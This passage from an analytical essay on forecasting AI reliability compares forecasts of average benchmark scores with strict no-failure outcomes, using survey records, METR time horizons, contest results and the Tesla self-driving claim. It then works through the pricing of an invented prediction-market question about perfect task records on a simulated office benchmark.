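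The Shuttle became safer largely because NASA redesigned it after each disaster. AI systems improve much faster. A developer may replace a model within months, so a forecast based on the old version's failure rate can soon be too pessimistic. A failure-free record also becomes weaker evidence after a replacement, because the new version may fail in ways the old one didn't. Pooling results from several versions doesn't give the current version's reliability, just as averaging the Shuttle's 1981 and 2011 flights wouldn't have given its reliability in 2011.

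NASA could never have flown the 2,995 missions without a loss needed to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, but an AI evaluator can run an office agent 2,995 times on disposable copies of a database. For tasks like these, a claim of very high reliability without supporting test results deserves even less trust than the NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 did.

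## How AI forecasts have fared on lenient and strict bars

The Shuttle took 30 years to fly 135 missions. Forecasts about AI often resolve within a year, but most of those resolved so far concern average benchmark scores. A good record on these questions shows that forecasters can estimate p, the single-trial success rate, but not that they can estimate the chance of a long run without a failure.

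### Average scores

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group wasn't sceptical. Soon after the survey, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made statistical forecasts for three of the benchmarks in the survey.

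| Benchmark | Pimpale, simple agent | Pimpale, best agents | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

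Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores from ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. The leading models' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line with release date. The researchers extended that line, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected rating into a benchmark score. When they tested the method on 38 older models, its typical error for the leading models was about 9.5 percentage points.

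They made separate forecasts for a simple agent with a few basic tools and for agents with the best published supporting software. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

The forecast for the best agents was six points too high, which is within the method's typical error, but the forecast for simple agents was far too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on a version of the test that gives every model the same bare tools, according to the programmer Simon Willison. That setup isn't identical to the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but it is close enough to show that their forecast was too low. They expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, and the actual gap was about four. Newer models probably need much less help from the software around them.

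Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, as the discussion of *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* notes, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April. The forecast had looked too optimistic in January, but it was about a month early. For simple agents, they expected 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a simple agent on 1 September 2026, at least 16 months ahead of the forecast.

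That last rise matters more for strict questions than for lenient ones. Going from 80.9% to 97.0% adds 16 points to the average, but it raises the chance of solving ten randomly chosen tasks in a row from 12% to 74%. (OpenAI had stopped recommending the benchmark by then, so some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.)

Epoch AI was puzzled that scores stopped near 81% in 2025, since it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. In its own runs, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. A forecaster who treated 87% as the highest possible score would have ruled out the higher score that came within months.

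On Cybench, the survey's median forecast was 20 points too low. Few respondents explained their answers. Of those who did, some hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The second reason was sensible, but it concerned what companies would report rather than what the models could do, and it made the forecast less accurate.

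The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These thresholds are lenient because a model can reach them without performing well every time. The forecast for weapons risks was low partly because respondents doubted that models could give useful help to beginners.

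Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large panels on AI and other risks, have underestimated progress more consistently. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a November and December 2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when the Institute published the forecasts, and the Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

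A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the number the field as a whole could solve. Five successes in 15 are also consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecasts were too low, but a test this small gives little evidence of how far off they were.

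An older tournament gives stronger evidence of the same error. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
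|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't just pessimistic about technology in general. Individually, they were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

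Forecasters who expect very fast progress have instead overestimated it, at least on coding. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Overall, the group judged that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in its scenario.

### Forecasts of 80% success

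Forecasts of time horizons, the task lengths at which models reach a stated success rate, are the closest thing to a public forecasting record on reliability bars. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

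The median forecasts for the year's longest horizon were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The final figure can't be lower than that unless METR revises the measurement, and AI companies had more than seven months left in the year to exceed it.

The medians look like an extrapolation of the old trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, that trend gives 3.4 hours on 31 December, while doubling every four months, the pace since 2024, gives 6.4 hours. Growing at the four-month pace from the Mythos result, horizons would have reached about 12 hours by the end of the year. The panel may not have reasoned this way, but if it did, it misjudged the growth rate rather than reliability.

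The panel's longer forecasts are harder to explain. The median expert expected 80% success on 8-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Growing from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours takes less than one and a half doublings, so the horizon would reach 8 hours in late October 2026 at four months per doubling, or late February 2027 at seven. The experts' answers imply that the horizon would double in about seven months during 2026 and then take roughly three years or more to double again.

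One good reason to forecast a late date is that nobody may be able to make the measurement. If 50% horizons are about five times as long as 80% horizons, a model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably in May 2026. A question about what METR has measured could stay unresolved long after models reach that level, although METR's newer, longer tasks may help.

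The AI Futures Project's forecast for the same measure was far higher. By early 2026, the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line the group had originally published, which contained an error.

For the end of 2026, that central trajectory gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, which is 35 times the median expert's answer to the same question. Horizons would have had to double about every six weeks to reach it from the Mythos measurement. If the 80% horizon ended the year near 12 hours, the median expert would have been too low by a factor of three or four and the *AI 2027* trajectory too high by a factor of ten.

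Gary Marcus objected to 50% bars, and METR replied that the trends at 50% and 80% run in parallel. These results also allow a partial test of that reply. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon rose about sevenfold, from 26 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes. The 50% horizon also rose at least sevenfold, from 2 hours 17 minutes to at least 16 hours. Opus 4.5 had doubled the 50% horizon without changing the 80% horizon, but that divergence seems to have been temporary.

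This supports METR's reply only weakly, because the 16-hour figure is a lower limit and the 50% horizon may have grown faster. It also doesn't show what happens at 95% and 99%.

Inferring a strict result from an average score is risky. In the discussion of the Mythos system card, one commenter converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, using the time programmers had taken on each task. By this method, the rise from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 to 93.9% for Mythos Preview meant an increase in the 80% horizon from 1.9 hours to 11. METR later measured an 80% horizon less than a third as long. The commenter had distrusted the method from the start, because nobody knew the highest score the benchmark allowed, and near the top a small change in score changes the horizon hugely.

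*Hurtling through 2026* checks a prediction about the card-based video game *Slay the Spire 2*. The prediction's most ambitious version requires an AI agent to win as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. Agents in one project won 6 of 10 games at the basic difficulty, enough to resolve a question about a single win as "yes", but won none of 21 at a slightly higher one. After 21 losses, the true win rate at that difficulty could still be as high as 13%, but that is well below a top player's.

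### Three attempts at a perfect result

The Olympiad forecasts in the 2022 tournament were about winning a gold medal, which doesn't require a perfect score. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, and in 2025 gold required 35 of the 42 points. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, with five problems solved and no points for the sixth. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its answers, so its grading was less independent.

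Both systems failed the same problem. If it was beyond both of them, the chance of solving all six on a similar attempt was close to zero, and entering more systems of the same kind wouldn't have raised it much. Someone who knew only that each system had solved five out of six might have estimated p at 83% and put that chance at 33%.

A perfect score would also have earned gold, so a superforecaster who gave gold a 2.3% chance couldn't consistently give a perfect score a higher chance. The gold forecast received a Brier score of 0.95, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The same forecast for a perfect score by either of these two systems would have received almost exactly 0, because neither got one. Anyone who judged the forecaster only on the perfect-score question would have missed that they had underestimated how fast AI was improving.

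The 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a university competition, had 12 problems. OpenAI, competing in a separate AI track, said its system solved all 12. Google's system solved 10, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI also said its system solved 11 problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest one.

The contest rules allow resubmission with a time penalty, and an automatic judge reports whether each answer passed. With one submission per problem, OpenAI would have scored 11. The same performance therefore gives a yes to "Will an AI system solve every problem?" and a no to "Will an AI system solve every problem without a wrong answer?"

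Tesla's forecast, by contrast, was too optimistic. In October 2016, Elon Musk said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. No Tesla had made that drive by then.

The trip is about 2,800 miles. If interventions happen at a constant rate per mile, one every 4,000 miles gives an even chance of a crossing without one, and a 90% chance requires a rate of one every 27,000 miles. Tesla reported to California's vehicle regulator that its test cars left autonomous mode 182 times in about 550 miles in 2016, or once every three miles. Some of those interventions were surely unnecessary, and the tests covered only a few cars. Still, an even chance on a single crossing would have required the rate to fall more than a thousandfold in about a year.

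Tesla didn't need an even chance of success on a single crossing, though, because it could have tried repeatedly and shown only the clean run. With one intervention every 1,000 miles, a single crossing has a 6% chance of being clean, but 20 independent attempts have a 71% chance of producing at least one clean crossing. The length of the trip made this a strict bar, but allowing repeated attempts made it more lenient. At the end of 2025, eight years late, Tesla owner David Moss reported driving from Los Angeles to South Carolina without intervening. Many owners could have tried, so one clean crossing doesn't show that the next car would manage it.

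### Track records that mix the two

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of all its resolved questions about AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Critics who had called the community's performance close to chance had used only some of the questions.

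The analysis also shows that 64 questions can establish little. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated community, and in nearly a quarter of the simulations the community's Brier score was worse than 0.207. A Brier score depends on how uncertain the events are as well as on how good the forecasters are.

Forecasters did better on 88 questions that asked for a date or a quantity. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible cut-off, so a question about a benchmark result becomes a series of questions about whether the result will exceed 10%, 20% and so on. The community scored 0.096, compared with the 0.172 that a forecaster would have scored by treating every outcome as equally likely.

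Metaculus' more recent *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* took its question from the AI Digest survey. Its latest estimate was 81.8%, less than a point from the result and much closer than the survey's 88%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people could update their Metaculus forecasts as new models came out, while the survey respondents answered at the start. Newer work on Metaculus data, such as *AI forecasting in 2026*, is mostly about how well AI systems forecast, and finds that the best human forecasters are still ahead.

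None of these records separates lenient questions from strict ones. Metaculus grouped its questions by subject, including capabilities, AI-related laws and company funding. Someone would have to sort the questions by resolution criteria to find out whether forecasters are worse at forecasting no-failure thresholds than at forecasting average scores.

The closest comparison is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), though its forecasters are language models rather than people. The researchers turned 4,760 published scientific results into forecasting questions. Many of the yes-or-no questions came in two versions, one true to the published result and one altered. All six models did about as well as chance. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

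In one example, the question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a type of compound strengthens opioid pain relief in mice without adding to the side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", reasoning that such a narrow claim was unlikely to come true by then. It answered "yes" to an altered version, but the published result matched the original. Lowering a claim's probability for each extra condition is normally correct, but it fails if the question writer copied the conditions from something that had already happened. Forecasters can therefore score worse on this kind of test because of a habit they need for strict questions about the future.

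The results that people check forecasts against also have problems. An audit titled *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became a study of why the data weren't good enough. Benchmark versions don't always keep the same scale, testing methods change, and many results come from a few sources. If a change in how a test is run shifts a score by two points, it hardly matters for a forecast of an average score, but it can decide whether a system has a perfect record.

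*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will exceed 90% on a given test, may be badly calibrated on long and vague ones. Similarly, forecasters who are well calibrated on average scores may be badly calibrated on no-failure thresholds, even when both questions are short and precise.

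### Two errors that can cancel out

The benchmark record suggests that forecasters often underestimate p, the chance of success on a single trial. The experiments with marbles suggest that people overestimate the chance of many successes in a row, given p. A forecaster can make both errors at once, in which case the first lowers a no-failure forecast and the second raises it.

Suppose a system's true success rate is 0.95 and a forecaster believes it is 0.85. The true chance of ten successes in ten independent trials is 60%. If the forecaster multiplies correctly, the answer is $0.85^{10}$, or 20%, which is far too low. If the forecaster ignores the number of trials, the answer is 85%, which is far too high. If the forecaster discounts only partly, as if there were three trials, the answer is 61%, which is close to the true chance only because the two errors nearly cancel.

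In general, write $\hat{p}$ for the forecaster's estimate of the single-trial rate, and m for the number of trials that the forecaster's discount would fit. The forecast is too high when

$$\hat{p}^{\,m} > p^k, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad m < k\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln \hat{p}}$$

When failures are rare, this reduces to comparing two ratios, the estimated failure rate to the actual rate and the actual number of trials to the number the forecaster allows for. If both ratios are three, the forecast will be about right. If the first ratio is larger, the forecast is too low.

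The AI Digest survey shows how large the first error can be. In the table, each benchmark's score is taken as the chance of solving a random task, and success means solving ten different tasks in a row. The last column gives the break-even value of m. A forecaster who started from the survey's median and discounted for fewer trials than that would overestimate the chance of ten successes.

| Benchmark | Median forecast of p | Actual p | Ten in a row, from the forecast | Ten in a row, actual | Break-even m |
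|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 0.8% | 14% | 4.2 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6% | 4% | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 28% | 12% | 16.6 |

On Cybench, forecasters underestimated p by enough to offset even a fairly serious failure to lower their forecasts for the strict bar. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of the average success rate was seven points too high, which was enough to more than double the forecast chance of ten successes in a row, even for a forecaster who multiplied correctly. Any failure to lower the forecast enough for the strict bar would have made that overestimate worse.

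Whether a forecast is too low or too high probably depends on who makes it. Dealers in sports parlays are good at multiplying probabilities, so if such dealers priced a no-failure contract on AI, their mistakes would come mainly from their estimate of p, and the record so far suggests that they would more often price it too low than too high. A person who has just watched an impressive demonstration is more likely to pay too much for the contract. The best-documented failures loosely fit this pattern. Superforecasters with no stake in AI gave it almost no chance of Olympiad gold, while Musk promised a crossing that was nearly impossible given his company's own test data. But Musk also had a commercial reason for optimism, so his promise isn't clear evidence of how people combine probabilities.

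Correcting only one of two errors can make a forecast worse. Suppose p is really 0.95, so the chance of ten successes in ten independent trials is about 60%. A forecaster who believes p is 0.85 and discounts for only three trials answers 61%, which is nearly right because the errors offset each other. Correcting only the number of trials would lower the answer to 20%, and correcting only p would raise it to 86% ($0.95^3$), while correcting both would give 60%.

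A survey could measure both errors by asking each person for the single-trial success rate and the chance of ten trials without a failure. If someone answers 85% and 60%, the second answer is what the first would imply for $\ln 0.60/\ln 0.85$, or about three, independent trials instead of ten. Repeated runs would then show whether 85% was a good estimate of p, and whether the tasks varied enough to justify such a small discount.

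## Pricing one question from start to finish

This example uses an invented question: "By 31 December 2027, will a publicly available model pass at least 70% of the 507 THINKINGBOX-BENCH tasks on all 20 of 20 attempts?" The benchmark is the set of simulated office tasks from Li and colleagues, and a model must pass at least 355 of them to reach 70%. The best result so far is 241, by Claude Opus 5. In December 2026, a forecaster has to estimate the chance that some model will pass at least 114 more tasks than that within a year, and the chance that someone will run the test and publish the result.

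### What the criteria leave open

The question states the tasks, the number of attempts and the required share, but not who runs the test. A full run takes 10,140 trials, which Li and colleagues estimate cost about $3,200 in model fees for Opus 5 and $1,700 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting the simulated user. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains how outsiders can repeat the run. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from running the test, but nobody is required to run it. The published results don't include Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, whether Fable 5.2 or Astra scored higher on another benchmark depended on the supporting software.

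Li and colleagues count a crash as a failed attempt, while the software described in Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* reports crashes separately. If one attempt in 1,000 crashes at random, counting crashes as failures would spoil about 2% of otherwise perfect records, or seven out of 355. Hugging Face accepts only version 1.0 of the benchmark as official, so the question needs a rule in case Microsoft later repairs some tasks.

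Resolving the question from a headline figure could give the wrong answer. Microsoft reported a pass^20 of 25.25% for GPT-5.4, and Li and colleagues later reported 30.62%, although both found perfect records on 128 tasks. The question asks for the share of tasks with perfect records, which is 25.25%, while 30.62% is a plug-in estimate.

The question's wording does not exclude a model trained for this test. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 187 similar tasks from outside the benchmark. This raised its average single-trial success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. The 507 test tasks are also public, so a developer could train on them directly.

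Running the whole test several times and publishing the best result would help much less. Under the beta curve fitted earlier to Opus 5, the model's number of perfect records would typically vary by about four between full runs, because luck mostly averages out over 507 tasks.

### Projecting the share

Perfect records rose from 70 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 241 for Opus 5, released about half a year later. A newer model can also do worse, as GPT-5.6 Sol did compared with GPT-5.4.

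Model release dates are a better guide to the pace of progress than publication dates. GPT-5.4 held the record when Microsoft launched the benchmark in August 2026, and soon afterwards a revised version of the paper reported 241 for Opus 5. Most of that jump came from testing newer models rather than from a few weeks of progress.

The projection also needs a cap, since some tasks may be impossible to pass every time. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt at 31 tasks, so at most 6% are impossible for every model. Other tasks may have debatable answers. In one, a customer asks for an update on a missing parcel, the agent reports the status of the support ticket, and the customer says that solves the problem. The attempt fails because company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold.

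The simulated customer can also spoil a perfect record by inventing or contradicting facts. Automatic checks flagged nine customer replies in a sample of 1,000 conversations with Opus 5, and about half of those were probably real errors. If every real error ruined an attempt and the errors were spread evenly across tasks, about 9% of tasks would have at least one ruined attempt in 20. Many of these errors are probably harmless, so a forecaster might use half that figure. Together with the 31 tasks, this puts the cap at about 90% of the benchmark, or 456 tasks.

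The **fast assumption** is that the shortfall from the cap shrinks by 44% twice more by the end of 2027. Opus 4.6 was 386 tasks below the cap and Opus 5 was 215 below it, so one new model removed 44% of the shortfall. Two more 44% reductions would leave a shortfall of 67, which gives 389 perfect records, or 77%. One reduction would give only 336, and reaching 355 would take about 1.3 reductions.

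The **slow assumption** is that models become more consistent but learn to do few new tasks. Opus 5 had mixed results on 160 tasks. If the best model of 2027 turns half of those into perfect records and gains no others, it will have perfect records on 321 tasks, or 63%. Average scores give this pessimism some support. The best pass@1 rose only from 65.4% for GPT-5.4 to 66.5% for Opus 5, and a model can't have perfect records on 70% of tasks unless its pass@1 is at least 70%.

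### Combining the scenarios

The fast projection is 34 tasks above the threshold of 355, and the slow one is 34 below it. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts of benchmark averages had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, and a forecast of perfect records is unlikely to be more accurate. If the error in each projection is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, the chance of reaching the threshold is 76% under the fast assumption and 24% under the slow one.

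The remaining inputs are judgements:

- The fast assumption gets a weight of 60%. Any developer's model counts, and by the deadline Opus 5 will be well over a year old.
- There is a 90% chance that the benchmark is sound enough for 70% to be reachable. The other 10% allows for defects as common as those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.
- If a model can pass, there is a 75% chance that someone publishes a full run in time. Li and colleagues have already extended the results from 12 models to 18, but interest may fade, and a model released in November 2027 may not get its 20 attempts by the deadline.

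The arithmetic is then

$$(0.6 \times 0.76 + 0.4 \times 0.24) \times 0.90 \times 0.75 \approx 0.55 \times 0.675 \approx 0.37$$

A "yes" contract is therefore worth about 37 cents. The price falls to 30 cents if the weight on the fast assumption is 40%, and rises to 44 cents if it is 80%. It falls to 25 cents if the chance of publication is 50%, and rises to 45 cents if it is 90%, so whether anyone runs the test and publishes the result matters at least as much as the pace of progress.

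### What the shortcuts would give

A forecaster who uses pass@1 in place of pass^20 would put Opus 5 at 66.5%, only 3.5 points below the threshold. With the same scenarios and discounts, they would price the question at 55 cents, which is 18 cents too high.

The other shortcut raises pass@1 to the twentieth power, which puts Opus 5 at 0.03%. By that formula, a model needs a pass@1 of 98.2% to reach the threshold. That is above the cap, so the price would be close to zero, about 37 cents too low.

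### How the price depends on the bar

The table uses the same scenarios, weights and two discounts wherever possible. The current figures for 5 and 18 successes come from the fitted beta curve. The projections assume that tasks with mixed results in 2027 will succeed as often as Opus 5's mixed-result tasks do now.

| Requirement | Best score now | Slow | Fast | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of tasks, 20 of 20 attempts | 47.5% | 63% | 77% | 37 cents |
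| 70% of tasks, at least 18 of 20 (a 90% rate) | about 56% | 67% | 80% | 45 cents |
| 70% of tasks, 5 of 5 attempts | about 55% | 67% | 80% | 45 cents |
| 70% average single-trial success | 66.5% | 73% | 85% | 55 cents |
| 70% of tasks, at least 1 of 20 | 93.9% | already met | already met | about 99 cents |
| 90% of tasks, 20 of 20 attempts | 47.5% | 63% | 77% | about 2 cents |

Eleven of the 18 tested models already meet the bar of one success in 20, so the only doubt about that bar is whether existing results count. A bar that no model has met can be worth at most 67.5 cents, because the discounts for defects and for missing results apply even if progress is certain.

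Allowing two failures per task adds only eight cents to the price, because Opus 5's success rate is just below 100% on few tasks. Raising the required share of tasks from 70% to 90% lowers the price almost to zero, because the question then requires 457 perfect records and the cap is 456. A phrase such as "a 90% rate" could mean either change.

### Signs that the estimate is wrong

A "yes" contract on a stricter question should never cost more than one on a looser question that resolves from the same run. Suppose "yes" costs 37 cents for 20 of 20 and 30 cents for at least 18 of 20. A trader can buy "yes" on the looser question for 30 cents and "no" on the stricter one for 63. The pair costs 93 cents and always pays at least a dollar, because any model that meets the stricter bar also meets the looser one.

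Another test is to write down prices for one, five and 20 attempts before looking at the calculations. If all three are the same, the forecaster has ignored the number of attempts. The prices need not fall steeply, and in this example they go from 55 cents to 45 to 37.

A forecast that assumes the same success rate for every task is also very sensitive to that rate. Raising it from 97% to 99% would raise the expected share of perfect records from 54% to 82%, so the forecast would depend mostly on a two-point difference that nobody can predict a year ahead. Relying on a single projection of the final share causes the same problem. The fast projection alone implies that the threshold is certain to be reached, and the slow one alone implies that it is certain not to be, so the forecast has to include the uncertainty around each.

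### What should change the price

| New result | Revised estimate | New price |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2027, a new model has about 336 perfect records | 75% chance that a later one reaches 355; discounts ease to 95% and 85% | 61 cents |
| The next top models from Anthropic and OpenAI have no more than 241 | Weight on the fast assumption falls to 20% | 23 cents |
| A new model has a pass@1 of 80%, with no repeated runs | Weight on the fast assumption rises to 75% | 43 cents |
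| Microsoft promises to test every leading model through 2027 | Chance of publication rises to 95% | 47 cents |
| Nobody publishes a new score by July 2027 | Chance of publication falls to 50% | 25 cents |
| An audit finds that under 5% of tasks are faulty | The 10% discount for defects disappears | 41 cents |
| An audit finds that no model could pass over 30% of tasks consistently | The threshold is out of reach | close to zero |

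The pass@1 result moves the price by only six cents because it doesn't show how consistent the model is. The share of tasks with a perfect record is 71% of pass@1 for Opus 5 and 78% for Astra. At those ratios, a pass@1 of 80% implies perfect records on 57% to 62% of tasks, which is progress but still short of 70%. A pass@1 below 70% would be more informative, because it would rule that model out without repeated runs.

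If a developer announces 355 or more perfect records, the price should rise to perhaps 90 cents at first. After that, the price depends on whether the model was publicly available, whether the developer used version 1.0, whether it trained the model on the test tasks, and how it counted crashed attempts.
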